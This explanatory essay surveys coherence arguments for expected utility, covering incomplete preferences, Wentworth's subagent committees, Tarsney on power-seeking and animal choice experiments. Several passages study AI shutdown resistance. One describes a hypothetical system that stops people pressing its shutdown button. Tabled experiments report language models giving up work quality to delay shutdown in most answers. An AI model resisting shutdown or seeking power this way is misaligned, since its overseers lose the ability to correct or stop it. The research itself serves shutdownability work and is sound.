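If past choices constrain later ones, an agent with gaps in its preferences might gradually start to behave like one without them. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) raised this objection to a version of Thornley's policy. The commenter suggested that the agent in effect adds a new preference each time it makes a choice that its preferences don't settle. Thornley agreed, but said that the preferences would become complete only after the agent had chosen from a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

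Petersen (2023) studies both the policy and this objection formally in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Under Petersen's rule, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable from its current position and picks any that wasn't strictly worse than another such plan at an earlier point. An agent that follows this rule never accepts what is, by its own preferences, a sure loss, or passes up a sure gain. Petersen proves this for agents that replan at every step and for agents that predict their own later choices. It follows almost immediately for resolute agents.

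The results also hold when the agent is uncertain what will happen. For agents that replan, the proof requires that the probability of an event not depend on what they intend to do after it. Petersen assumes that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. This is weaker than assuming transitivity, but it still excludes the coffee drinker's preferences about lumps of sugar.

Petersen calls the gradual closing of gaps in an agent's preferences "trammelling", and argues that it doesn't happen if the agent knows from the start which choices it may face. A hungry and thirsty mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which one it will reach, but this doesn't mean that it preferred that one, because it could have set off in either direction.

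John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, replied that this only moves the trammelling to the start, because the agent picks a plan and then behaves as though its preferences were complete. He gave the example of a system that can't compare having its shutdown button pressed with not having it pressed. If it happened to pick a plan in which nobody pressed the button, it might then stop people from pressing it. Petersen is right that the mule still has a gap, but anyone who wants to use gaps to control a machine will care about what the machine does once it has picked a plan.

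Unexpected options can also close gaps. Suppose the trader gives up the egg for the album and expects no further trades. Someone then makes her exchange the album for either the egg minus a dollar or a violin that she can't compare with the egg. Because she has already turned down the egg, the policy rules out the egg minus a dollar, so she must take the violin, although her preferences alone would have allowed either.

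Petersen proves a limit on this. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but never two from different classes. Then it can still choose freely among the best options from each class, however many surprises there are. The egg and the album don't fall into separate classes like this. Adding a million dollars to the egg would presumably settle the choice, so some versions of the egg are comparable with the album and others aren't. The limit applies when no improvement, however large, would make two options comparable.

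### Several utility functions at once

We can describe Robert's gap mathematically by scoring each plan at every exchange rate w between 1 and 10. A plan's score is w times the number of children it saves, plus the number of older people it saves. Robert prefers one plan to another if it scores at least as high at every rate and higher at some rate. If one plan scores higher at some rates and lower at others, he has a gap.

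The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that we can describe incomplete preferences between lotteries in much the same way. Suppose an agent's preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a suitable continuity condition, but may not be complete. There is then a set U of utility functions such that

A ≽ B exactly when EUᵤ(A) ≥ EUᵤ(B) for every u in U

Here EUᵤ is the expected utility calculated with the function u. If one function is enough, the result is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. So an agent's preferences can be incomplete and still keep most of the structure of expected utility theory.

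In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann showed that, under similar conditions, there is a single utility function that gives A a higher expected utility than B whenever the agent prefers A to B. But a higher expected utility doesn't always mean that the agent prefers that option, because the function also ranks options between which the agent has a gap. The trader could use a rate of five in this way without ever going against his preferences, but someone who saw only that rate couldn't work out where his gaps were.

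An agent's beliefs can be incomplete too. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* drops completeness from a set of axioms that covers both probabilities and utilities. The result is a convex set of expected utility calculations, in which the value of an outcome may depend on the state of the world. At least one of these calculations combines an ordinary probability distribution with an ordinary utility function, but ensuring that they all do requires a stronger axiom.

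### A committee with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth treats an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee that changes nothing without unanimous agreement. Suppose one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and the other wants mushrooms. Both will accept adding either topping. But the first will veto replacing pepperoni with mushrooms, and the second will veto replacing mushrooms with pepperoni.

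The committee never trades in a circle, and nobody can make it pay for something it already had. But no utility function over pizzas describes its choices, because it keeps whichever topping it has. Thornley's trader, by contrast, might accept a swap in either direction.

Wentworth argues that we can describe any finite set of preferences without cycles as a committee of this kind. Each member gives every option a number, and the committee makes a change only if it lowers nobody's number. Mathematicians call the minimum number of members needed the order dimension of the preferences, which is two in the pizza example.

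This kind of agent can also have preferences that depend on how it reached its present state. Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Trading moves wealth from some traders to others, and the market's later behaviour depends on who now has it, even if prices are the same. The traders who gained wealth will never agree to give it back, so the market cannot rank the two distributions of wealth. He suggests that human behaviour also depends on its history, and that a committee may be a better model of people than a single utility function.

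A reader objected that preferences with gaps don't show that anyone's brain contains separate agents that negotiate. Wentworth conjectured in reply that evolution might favour such agents, because a committee still avoids cycles when its members change, while most changes to other designs would introduce waste. The essay's argument doesn't cover uncertainty.

### The contract

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such a committee wastes anything. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that its members could all do better by signing a contract that closes the gaps. Their committee consists of John and David, who have to share a pizza and value the toppings as follows:

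| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have a mushroom pizza, John will veto a swap for anchovy, and if they have an anchovy pizza, David will veto a swap for pepperoni. So they can never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

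Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. Someone will offer them anchovy if they have mushroom, and pepperoni if they have anchovy. With their vetoes they keep what they have, which is worth 1.5 to John and 2 to David on average. If they agree beforehand to give up both vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which is worth 2 to John and 2.5 to David on average, so they both gain.

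The contract has to account for how likely each offer is. If they start with anchovy 75% of the time, giving up both vetoes would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. David could instead agree to a random draw that gives him a one-third chance of giving up his veto. They would then have anchovy 75% of the time, as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom the other 25%. John's average would rise from 1.25 to 1.5 and David's from 2.5 to 2.75.

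A utility function now describes their choices, whichever way the draw comes out. If David gives up his veto, they rank the toppings in the order sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If he keeps it, pepperoni and anchovy can have the same utility, because every other topping is either better than both or worse than both. Wentworth and Lorell argue that contracts like this can close every gap that prevents a utility function from describing a committee's choices, and that the committee has a reason to keep making them until no gaps remain.

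They describe their argument as a sketch, and it needs several assumptions:

- John and David agree about how likely each offer is, and every relevant offer has some chance of being made.
- They can bind themselves to the contract, and don't fall out over how to share the gains.
- They look ahead when they sign it, but judge each later offer as though it were the last.

Thornley objected to the combination in the last assumption. If John and David can look ahead while they trade, they don't need a contract. They can follow what he calls the Caprice Rule, which excludes any series of trades if another available series would be at least as good for both of them and better for one. When they know that anchovy will lead to pepperoni, they will trade mushroom for anchovy. If they can't look ahead, they will never find out what they missed, so the loss gives them no reason to change.

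Wentworth replied that an agent may look ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley answered that the agent can treat an uncertain offer as a lottery. If choosing anchovy gives a 50% chance of being offered pepperoni later, John and David can compare mushroom with that lottery, and again exclude any option that is worse for both of them. This works if they can foresee the possible offers and their probabilities. But the more they have to calculate in advance, the more attractive a simple contract becomes.

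The remaining case is a designer, such as a programmer, evolution or a training process, that looks ahead for an agent that can't. Thornley accepts that such a designer could sometimes reduce losses by closing gaps, but only if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose the agent chooses the egg with probability p and the album otherwise. Half the time, choosing the album would have led to the egg plus a dollar, and half the time, choosing the egg would have led to the album plus a dollar. The agent misses a dollar with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so the designer gains nothing by making it always choose the egg or always the album.

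Thornley also concedes that an agent with gaps in its preferences may be indifferent to closing them, since doing so need not lead it to anything it likes less. He says he is still looking for a way round this problem. So an agent might lose its gaps by accident, even if they waste nothing.

### Training agents to have gaps

Thornley wants to keep preference gaps because he thinks they could make AI systems easier to shut down. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), he proposes training agents to have no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time. For any given running time, they would still prefer good work to bad. If the gap were wide enough, such an agent would not give up any quality in its work to delay a shutdown.

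Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried this with simple agents that collect coins in a grid. The agent can press a button that delays its shutdown. The experimenters run it many times in the same grid and reward it in round i by

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × (coins collected / most coins possible in a run of that length)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, k is the number of possible run lengths, and n is how many times the agent has already chosen this length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short one in its first two rounds. In round 3, the multiplier is 0.9 for another short run and about 1.11 for a long one. An agent earns the most by varying the length and collecting as many coins as it can in each run, and the agents learned to do both.

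In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks that move around grids and to four language models. They reran the language model experiments in October 2026 after finding that the order of the options had caused part of their earlier results. In a typical training question, the model can choose to be shut down after 50,000 steps with an analysis that scores 5 or 3, or after 100,000 steps with one that scores 9 or 7. The training rewards it for choosing unpredictably between the 5 and the 9 and for avoiding the 3 and the 7.

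We can tell from such questions that the models are learning a gap in their preferences rather than a tie. A model that was indifferent between the two lengths when the scores were 5 and 9 would choose predictably when they were 3 and 6 or 5 and 10, unless the changes in the two scores happened to cancel out. The trained models kept choosing unpredictably on new tasks with varied scores.

The experimenters then asked the models a different kind of question. In one example, a legal summary will score 3 if shutdown comes early (a 65% chance) and 9 if it comes late. The model can spend some of its time raising the chance of a late shutdown from 35% to 75%, but this lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.5, although the summary is worse whether shutdown comes early or late. A model with the intended gap should refuse.

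In the table, "ordinary" models were trained the same way, except that their reward depended only on the score. Unpredictability ranges from 0, for a model that always chooses the same length, to at most 1. With only eight answers per question, a model that chose by fair coin toss would average about 0.9. The last two columns give the share of answers that gave something up to delay shutdown, first on the main test and then on one where doing so raised the expected score by only about 0.4.

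| Model | Unpredictability, ordinary → gap training | Paid to delay, main test | Paid to delay, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 → 0.80 | 87% → 68% | 71% → 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 → 0.76 | 98% → 93% | 91% → 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 → 0.65 | 86% → 66% | 76% → 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 → 0.88 | 94% → 75% | 93% → 71% |

The models learned the gap well on questions like those in their training, but it carried over only partly to the new questions. On the main test, all four still gave something up to delay shutdown in at least about two thirds of their answers.

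Cullen and colleagues also checked whether the training had just made the models more random. The trained models still delayed shutdown in at least 95% of their answers when doing so improved the work, and in at most 8% when it lowered even the expected score. Randomness alone couldn't have moved Qwen from above 50% to 45% on the small-gain test.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such gaps make agents less useful. In one of his grids, pressing the button gives an agent time to collect every coin. An agent with the intended gap presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer run would bring. Cullen and colleagues report that their grid agents did 11% to 17% better than ordinary ones on new grids, but their measure compares each run only with the best run of the same length. They acknowledge that this isn't what people usually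 mean by usefulness, which they plan to test separately.

Thorstad's agent wastes nothing, by its own preferences, when it leaves the button alone. But its developers lose something if they want coins, so they have a reason to train the gap away. In the experiments with language models, training on the score alone reduced such gaps. Qwen's unpredictability fell from 0.23 to 0.03, and the other three models, which started with smaller gaps, also became more predictable.

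## A robot that only twitches: when a utility function says nothing

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that even if an agent that avoids waste must have a utility function, we learn nothing from this about what the agent will do. If Shah is right, the argument from efficiency fails at the premise Bales calls informativeness.

One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. Suppose we know the robot's policy, which specifies what it will do after any possible history. We can then give it a utility function that scores each action a after each history h:

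- U(h, a) = 1 if the robot's policy is to do a after h
- U(h, a) = 0 if it is not

The robot earns a point at every step by twitching exactly as it does. No other behaviour earns more, so the robot maximises U. We could do the same for a chess program or a thermostat, so every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. (If the robot could earn extra points by surviving longer, it might do better to break the pattern once and save itself. To prevent this, we can give it no more points after its first departure from the policy.)

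*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* notes that Shah agrees a robot trying to twitch as much as possible would be dangerous. It might guard its power supply, for instance, so that it could go on twitching. The robot in the example doesn't have that aim and would do nothing to stop someone from unplugging it.

Shah concludes that coherence doesn't make an agent goal-directed, though he leaves the meaning of "goal-directed" largely to intuition. Grace takes him to mean, roughly, an agent that behaves similarly across situations and gathers resources, unlike one that flops about or always picks the option labelled "A". Since some behaviour is harmless, a description that fits all behaviour can't show that advanced AI is dangerous. We need another reason to expect an AI system to pursue goals, for example that people will want to build one that does. Shah thinks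 there are good reasons of this kind, but that they don't follow from the theorems.

### States and histories

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, takes the objection further in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single moment between mutually exclusive outcomes. To apply them to behaviour over time, we have to decide what an outcome is. Ngo considers defining it as either a snapshot of the whole world at one instant (a world-state) or everything that happens from beginning to end (a world-trajectory).

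Ngo applies both readings of "outcome" to a traveller who, like Omohundro's driver, pays to go round three cities and ends up where he started. The traveller has wasted his money if outcomes are states, but if they are whole histories, he may have wanted a round trip, like someone who flies to Paris on holiday and then home. On the second reading, no behaviour can be incoherent, because some utility function will always give the highest score to the history that contains it.

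If we define utility over states of the world instead, we exclude some sensible goals. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand. No snapshot of the world could show whether she had succeeded, because people might have lost or forged the records of earlier years. Similarly, a musician who wants to play a whole piece won't be satisfied with playing the last note and falsely remembering the rest. Ngo adds that almost everyone cares somewhat about how they act as well as how things turn out.

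States also never repeat exactly. The traveller comes home older and with new memories, so he never faces the same options twice. This is the "Palo Alto after a lap" problem again. Gustafsson appeals to what rationality requires, but that won't help us predict a machine that cares about such details.

Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk instead about goal-directedness, a concept that is at least openly subjective. He later added that he was no longer confident in his two definitions, though he still stood by the broad argument.

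One reply is that a utility function can exist without being useful. To write down the twitching robot's function, we must already know every twitch, so the function can't help us predict the next one. But if we know a chess program is trying to win, we can predict something about its moves in positions we have never seen. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, if it is a good idea for you to model an agent as an expected utility maximiser, its behaviour will at least seem goal-directed to you.

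### Resources as a measuring stick

John Wentworth's reply is to specify what the utility function is about and then use a resource to test for it. Suppose a diner has an anchovy pizza and $10. She pays $1 to swap anchovy for pepperoni, $1 to swap pepperoni for mushroom, and $1 to swap mushroom for anchovy. If a utility function over toppings and money explains these trades, it must satisfy

u(anchovy, $10) < u(pepperoni, $9) < u(mushroom, $8) < u(anchovy, $7)

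But if she prefers more money when the pizza is the same, u(anchovy, $10) must be greater than u(anchovy, $7), so no such utility function describes her. A function over her whole history of swaps would still fit, but we were testing for one over pizza and money.

Wentworth calls money a "measuring stick" of utility. For money to play this role, more of it must be better, other things being equal, and amounts must add up, so that we can total what an agent spends on separate trades. The agent doesn't have to value every dollar equally.

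*Rational Degree of Belief Ceases to Be Additive* (2022) shows why it matters that amounts add up. It begins with an ordinary Dutch book. Someone who isn't sure which city is the capital of Tennessee values a note that pays $1 if it is Nashville at 70 cents, and one that pays $1 if it is Memphis at 10 cents. But he values a note that pays $1 if it is either city at 85 cents. A broker can take him through these exchanges:

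| What he holds | Why he accepts the change |
|---|---|
| 85 cents | |
| The note for either city | He values it at 85 cents |
| The Nashville note and the Memphis note | Together they pay the same as the note for either city |
| 70 cents and 10 cents | These are his values for the two notes |
| 80 cents | This is the total |

He loses five cents because his degrees of belief don't add up the way money does. If 70 cents and 10 cents added up to 85 cents, he would lose nothing.

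Some quantities combine in other ways. Suppose a farmer measures fuel by the diameter of the spherical tank it fills. Fuel from tanks x and y metres across fills a tank (x³ + y³)^(1/3) metres across, so tanks of 0.8 and 0.6 metres together fill one of about 0.9 metres. Now suppose each note pays out a full one-metre tank. If the farmer values one city's note at a 0.8-metre tank and the other's at a 0.6-metre tank, he must value a note that pays out for either city at about a 0.9-metre tank to avoid a sure loss. The paper proves that, in general, an agent's degrees of belief in incompatible claims must combine the same way as the resource the notes pay out.

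With fuel, we can solve this problem by measuring volume instead of diameter. The farmer's values are then about 51%, 22% and 73% of a full one-metre tank, which add up like ordinary probabilities. Wine is harder because two merchants may agree on every bottle's quality rating but disagree about which single bottle is worth as much as two others. Someone whose beliefs never lead them to lose wine to one merchant may still lose wine to the other. We therefore need to know how amounts of the resource combine before we call an agent's trades wasteful.

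We also need to know what the resources are. Wentworth asks what program we could run on a simulation of a world with unfamiliar physics to find whatever serves as money or energy there. He treats this as an open problem.

### A theorem without money

In 2024 Wentworth and David Lorell published *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, which assumes that only the final state matters. The theorem doesn't involve trades, money or anyone trying to exploit the agent.

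Suppose a robot can be in one of three rooms, A, B or C. At each step it can stay where it is or move to either of the other rooms. Let V(A), V(B) and V(C) be the values of finishing in each room, and suppose that nothing before the end has any value. The robot's policy is always to stay where it is. We can find out which values would make this policy optimal by considering its last move:

1. If the robot is in A, it stays there, although it could finish in B or C. This is optimal only if V(A) is at least as high as V(B) and V(C).
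2. If it is in B, it stays there too, so V(B) must be at least as high as V(A) and V(C).
3. By the same reasoning, V(C) must be at least as high as V(A) and V(B).
4. All three values must therefore be equal.

The twitching robot's policy maximises a utility function over final rooms only if that function gives every room the same value, in which case every policy is optimal. By contrast, a robot that always went to A would maximise any utility function that gives A the highest value.

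Wentworth and Lorell also identify every policy that fails in this way. If a policy sometimes leads to A when B was possible, and sometimes to B when A was possible, then A and B must have equal values. A policy fits only the trivial function if a chain of such equalities connects all the final states. If the robot stays in A or B but leaves C for A, for example, A and B must have equal values but C can have a lower one, such as 1 for A and B and 0 for C.

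The theorem also covers nearly optimal policies. If staying put is always within a small amount ε of the best possible result, the three rooms' values can't differ by more than ε.

To apply the theorem, we have to know what the robot would do in every room. If we only see it stay in A, we can't tell whether it likes A or would stay in any room. We also can't conclude that the robot is wasting anything by staying put. It may have no preferences about rooms, or it may have preferential gaps, like the committee that kept whichever pizza topping it had.

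Wentworth and Lorell call the theorem a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. The proof fails if the robot doesn't know which room it is in. The theorem also assumes that nothing before the end has value. If we could reward every step, we could reward each twitch enough to outweigh the value of the final room, and Shah's construction would work again.

Wentworth and Lorell accept this and conclude that coherence restricts agents that act now for the sake of something later. They compare this to electric fields. The right arrangement of charges can produce any field, but only certain fields are possible in a vacuum, away from the charges. Their assumption leaves out the author who wants people to read her book every year, since her goal isn't about the final state.

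### Does the agent want the resource?

The diner's three swaps count as waste only if she wants money. If we say that AI systems will want resources because they will have goals, we have assumed what Shah said the theorems couldn't prove.

Wentworth's defence is that a system that throws away resources such as money and energy is unlikely to have much effect on the world, because those resources are useful for so many goals. Such a system may still maximise some utility function, as a rock "optimises" for being a rock, but we have little reason to care about it. Wentworth calls this argument intuitive, not mathematical.

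In some cases we can check what someone wants. If the diner always takes $10 over $7 when the pizza is the same, she wants money, and we can use money to test her other choices without arguing in a circle. But we can't do this with a system that nobody has built yet.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how far we can predict what an agent will want without knowing its goals. He treats an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over final outcomes. To represent our ignorance, he picks the agent's utility function at random. The random process doesn't favour any outcome, and the only function it effectively excludes is indifference to everything, which is almost certain not to be picked.

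Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose a position that keeps all the lotteries it would otherwise have and adds new ones. If the new lotteries extend the old range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose that position, because it can then improve on its favorite old lottery by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

An agent that can already guarantee its favourite outcome is never in that situation, because the probability of that outcome can't rise above 1. The twitching robot's policy will produce its favourite history anyway, so the robot gains nothing from more power.

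Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power may extend an agent's options in every direction, but he says this involves quite a bit of idealisation. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then it may be impossible to say which position gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between being able to rule out one of them and being able to make one of them more likely:

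| What the agent can do | Resulting probabilities | Expected utility if three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | Expected utility if one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1/3 for each of the others | 1 | 1/3 |
| Favour one outcome | 1/2 for that one, 1/6 for each of the others | 5/6 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please would rather rule out the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please would rather favour the one good outcome. We can't predict the choice without some idea of which kind of agent we are likely to meet. Tarsney uses an example like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions can predict, for every pair, which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

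He finds his results most useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. They are less useful in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have far less power than that and seeking more is risky.

Tarsney's results give Wentworth some support, but they can't complete the argument from efficiency, because Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is sceptical that avoiding sure losses would make it do so. An agent that already has goals will often have a use for resources and a reason not to waste them, but this doesn't give the twitching robot any goals.

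### A force towards goals

Grace accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but denies that this makes coherence arguments useless for prediction. Even if these arguments don't rule out any behaviour, they may make some kinds more likely than others. An agent can also be incoherent by the standard of its own preferences even when some utility function fits everything it does.

Her example is an imaginary program called Assistant-Bot, which offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for one that also includes morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a more restricted membership than the original $5 one.

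An observer could suppose that Assistant-Bot wanted exactly this series of deals. But if it actually wants the user to have a good membership and to save money, and it weights these aims differently in each comparison, then its own preferences give it a reason to change how it chooses.

Grace also imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second couple to settle the matter eventually and drive off.

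Grace expects an agent that resolves its inner conflicts to end up with goals similar to those it started with. The creature that values red balls inconsistently will probably settle on a fixed exchange rate between red and blue balls, and is much less likely to start wanting the exact series of trades it used to make, or to ride a dolphin. It will also pursue its goals more effectively, just as a company wastes less effort if it stops rotating between three chief executives with different plans. Grace expects pressure towards coherence to make agents more goal-directed on the whole, and rarely to produce anything like the twitching robot.

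A strange preference may not cause any conflict within the agent. A program that values red balls more on Tuesdays is coherent. But if its owner won't pay $13 for a red ball, and it buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them together could have done better, so the owner has a reason to change the program.

Grace doesn't know how strong this force is. She notes that humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years. She also says the arguments may not apply to a creature with nothing like preferences.

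Ngo's main objection is that nobody can yet say what it means for a real agent to be an expected utility maximiser. Grace appeals to preferences inside the agent, but she explains a preference as a tendency to favour certain outcomes in a range of circumstances. This also describes behaviour, so Shah's objection applies to it too.

Ngo compares expected utility to health points in a computer game. A character with no points left dies, and you could prove theorems about why it is good to have more points. Real people also die if they suffer too much damage. But a doctor designing an artificial liver to have as many health points as possible would learn nothing about how a liver works. Another reader answered that health points would be very useful to a doctor deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but thought that people who design AI systems are like the doctor designing the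 liver.

This problem doesn't arise with the two cars because we can ask the passengers what they want. To apply Grace's argument to a neural network, we would need another way to find out whether parts of it conflict.

In his reply to Grace, Shah accepted that coherence arguments could explain how an agent with weak goals comes to have strong ones, but not why an intelligent system must have any goals. Grace largely agreed. She thought the force probably disappears for systems with no goals, and that its strength elsewhere is unclear.

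### What it means to become more like a maximiser

If everything already maximises some utility function, it isn't obvious how an agent could come closer to doing so. An essay from September 2025 on this question, *What do people mean when they say that something will become more …*, considers several answers and rejects these:

- The agent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to a greater degree. There are only four axioms, so this doesn't allow for many degrees.
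- Its utility function is simpler. But someone who wants coins with the greatest total value is no more or less rational than someone who wants coins with the greatest total size.
- It loses fewer resources by violating the axioms. But we can always redescribe a loss as the price of something the agent wanted.

The essay treats the agent's preferences as stable over time and unaffected by tiny differences in the situation. Someone who prefers a red apple in odd hours and a green one in even hours can lose money all day by paying to swap them. An agent whose preferences change with every small error in perception will also find it hard to satisfy them.

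Stable preferences alone aren't enough. We could describe any chess program as wanting to make whatever move it makes in each position. By that standard, Deep Blue would be just as good a maximiser as Stockfish, a much stronger modern program.

Wentworth replied that the agent has to care about some future state of the world. This rules out a utility function that only rewards each chess move as the program makes it. We can instead ask how well Deep Blue and Stockfish choose moves that lead to a win many turns later. Wentworth usually thinks of this concern as extending across space as well as time, but says the toy theorem gives some justification only for the part about time.

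Another reader suggested counting the exceptions we must add to a simple description of what an agent is trying to do. Some Go programs play at a superhuman level but behave as if certain circular patterns of stones were unbeatable. "Trying to win at Go" describes them well, with one exception. The count depends on the observer, because a more intelligent observer may notice exceptions that we miss. But unless we can find a simple aim behind the robot's twitches, we would need an exception for each twitch.

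## Birds and investors: whether competition removes inconsistent choosers

Competition could take the place of step 4 in the argument from efficiency, even if no agent ever notices its own waste. A robot that only twitched, for example, would not last long if it had to earn the money for its own electricity. Agents that waste resources end up with fewer of them, and after long enough the less wasteful agents should hold nearly all the resources. If inconsistent choices are wasteful, we should find few inconsistent choosers among animals and investors, which have competed for a long time.

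### Jays and raisins

Grey jays live in the northern forests of North America and hide food in trees for the winter, often in hundreds of places a day. In the autumn of 1997 the biologist Thomas Waite offered twelve semi-tame wild jays in Algonquin Park, Ontario, a choice between two wire-mesh tubes with raisins inside. To get the raisins, a jay had to hop into one of the tubes, and Waite presumed that going further in seemed more dangerous to it. He used three options:

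- A: one raisin, 28 cm into the tube
- B: two raisins, 42 cm into the tube
- C: three raisins, 56 cm into the tube

Each jay chose 50 times between the options in each pair. Waite varied the order of the pairs from bird to bird, and he swapped the positions of the two options after every visit in case a jay preferred the tube on one side.

| Pair | Average share of choices for the nearer option | Jays that chose it more than half the time |
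|---|---|---|
| A or B | 71% | 12 of 12 |
| B or C | 82% | 12 of 12 |
| A or C | 48% | 6 of 12 |

A jay that ranks A above B and B above C ought to choose A over C. Five of the twelve chose C more often than A, so their choices went in a circle. None of these five preferred C strongly enough to rule out chance once Waite corrected for the number of birds tested, so the safer conclusion is that the jays had no clear preference between A and C. But indifference would still violate transitivity. A jay that was indifferent between A and C would accept C in exchange for A, then give something up to swap C for B and again to swap B for A.

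The jays may have followed a simple rule, such as taking the nearer food unless the other tube held a lot more. Two extra raisins sometimes drew them further in, but one was not enough. Or their preferences may have changed as they stored more raisins. Waite checked each test for a trend and found only one, in a jay that chose C more often as its test of A against C went on.

We can't tell how much the jays lost, because nobody knows how many raisins make up for the danger of going an extra 14 cm into a mesh tube. Their ancestors also never faced such tubes, so natural selection had not acted on this choice.

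Some much simpler animals choose more consistently. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that the worms passed a test of utility maximisation that accounts for both the amount and the kind of food they get. It also describes an earlier experiment in which male fruit flies chose between pairs of females from ten inbred strains, and their choices formed a single ranking of all ten strains. So competition has not simply made cleverer animals more consistent than simpler ones.

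### When the best policy goes in a circle

In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014), McNamara, Trimmer and Houston proved that an animal sometimes has to choose inconsistently to get as much food as possible. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, their result assumes that the animal's present options help predict the ones it will have soon, and that at least one option takes a different length of time to handle from the others.

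A simple example meets both conditions. Suppose a bird eats three foods:

| Food | Energy | Time to eat | Energy per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berry | 3 units | 1 minute | 3 |
| Seed | 5 units | 2 minutes | 2.5 |
| Nut | 8 units | 4 minutes | 2 |

The bird finds a place with plenty of berries and seeds, where it can feed for 20 minutes. It then searches for 20 minutes and finds a place with plenty of seeds and nuts, where it can again feed for 20 minutes. After another 20-minute search it finds one berry and one nut, and a rival will take whichever it leaves. It searches for another 20 minutes, and the cycle starts again. To get the most energy per minute, it should choose as follows:

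1. Between berries and seeds, it should eat berries, which give it 60 units in 20 minutes instead of 50.
2. Between seeds and nuts, it should eat seeds, which give it 50 units instead of 40.
3. Between the one berry and the one nut, it should eat the nut. With the berry, the whole cycle yields 113 units in 101 minutes, or 1.119 per minute. With the nut, it yields 118 units in 104 minutes, or 1.135 per minute.

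In the third case, the nut gives the bird 5 more units for 3 more minutes. That is a better rate than the bird would average by moving on, because it spends so much of its time searching. At the other two places it can go straight to another berry or seed, so it gives up more by choosing a slow food.

The bird therefore prefers berries to seeds, seeds to nuts, and nuts to berries. If it had a fixed ranking of the three foods, it would eat less. The best ranking, berries first and nuts last, yields 1.119 units per minute.

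This bird wastes nothing, because it maximises a single score, energy per minute. An observer who wrote down only "nut" and "berry" has described its options too coarsely. The behavioural ecologist Tanya Latty, quoted in BioEd Online's *why irrational choices can be rational*, explains that a foraging animal is often deciding whether to spend time on one item or keep looking, rather than which of two items to eat. The commuter who travels in circles between home, work and weekends needed a fuller description for the same reason. We can add the extra details here and still count some choices as wasteful, because we decided that the bird was after energy before we looked at its choices.

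The same bird could waste food in a laboratory. Suppose it has inherited a rule of taking nuts over berries, and an experimenter offers it that pair 50 times in a row with no searching in between. It will get 2 units per minute when it could have had 3. This is a loss, but the bird's descendants would lose the habit only if they kept facing choices like these.

Earlier models, including one that Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer published in 2007, relied on changes in the animal's condition. Suppose a small bird needs 10 units of food to survive the night. If it has 8, it should take a certain 2 units over an even chance of 5 or nothing. If it has only 5, the certain 2 units won't save it, so it should gamble. An observer who ignored its reserves might see it prefer one option in the afternoon and the other in the evening. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations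 of Rationality in Animal Choice* notes that an option's value depends on the chooser's state as well as the option itself, which makes experiments on animals' consistency hard to interpret.

An animal's condition can also affect how much it loses by choosing badly. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* describes a monkey called Ada, whose choices between pairs of foods went in a circle several times when she was full. It reports that hunger made such choices more consistent. A full monkey loses little by picking the worse of two snacks, so we would expect weak pressure against her mistakes. However, Ada chose only twice between each pair, so a few careless choices could have produced the circles.

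*The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* distinguishes economic rationality, which requires consistent choices, from biological rationality. It suggests that natural selection may sometimes have caused economic irrationality indirectly. In the case of the foraging bird, the two standards can conflict if we describe the bird's options by the food alone.

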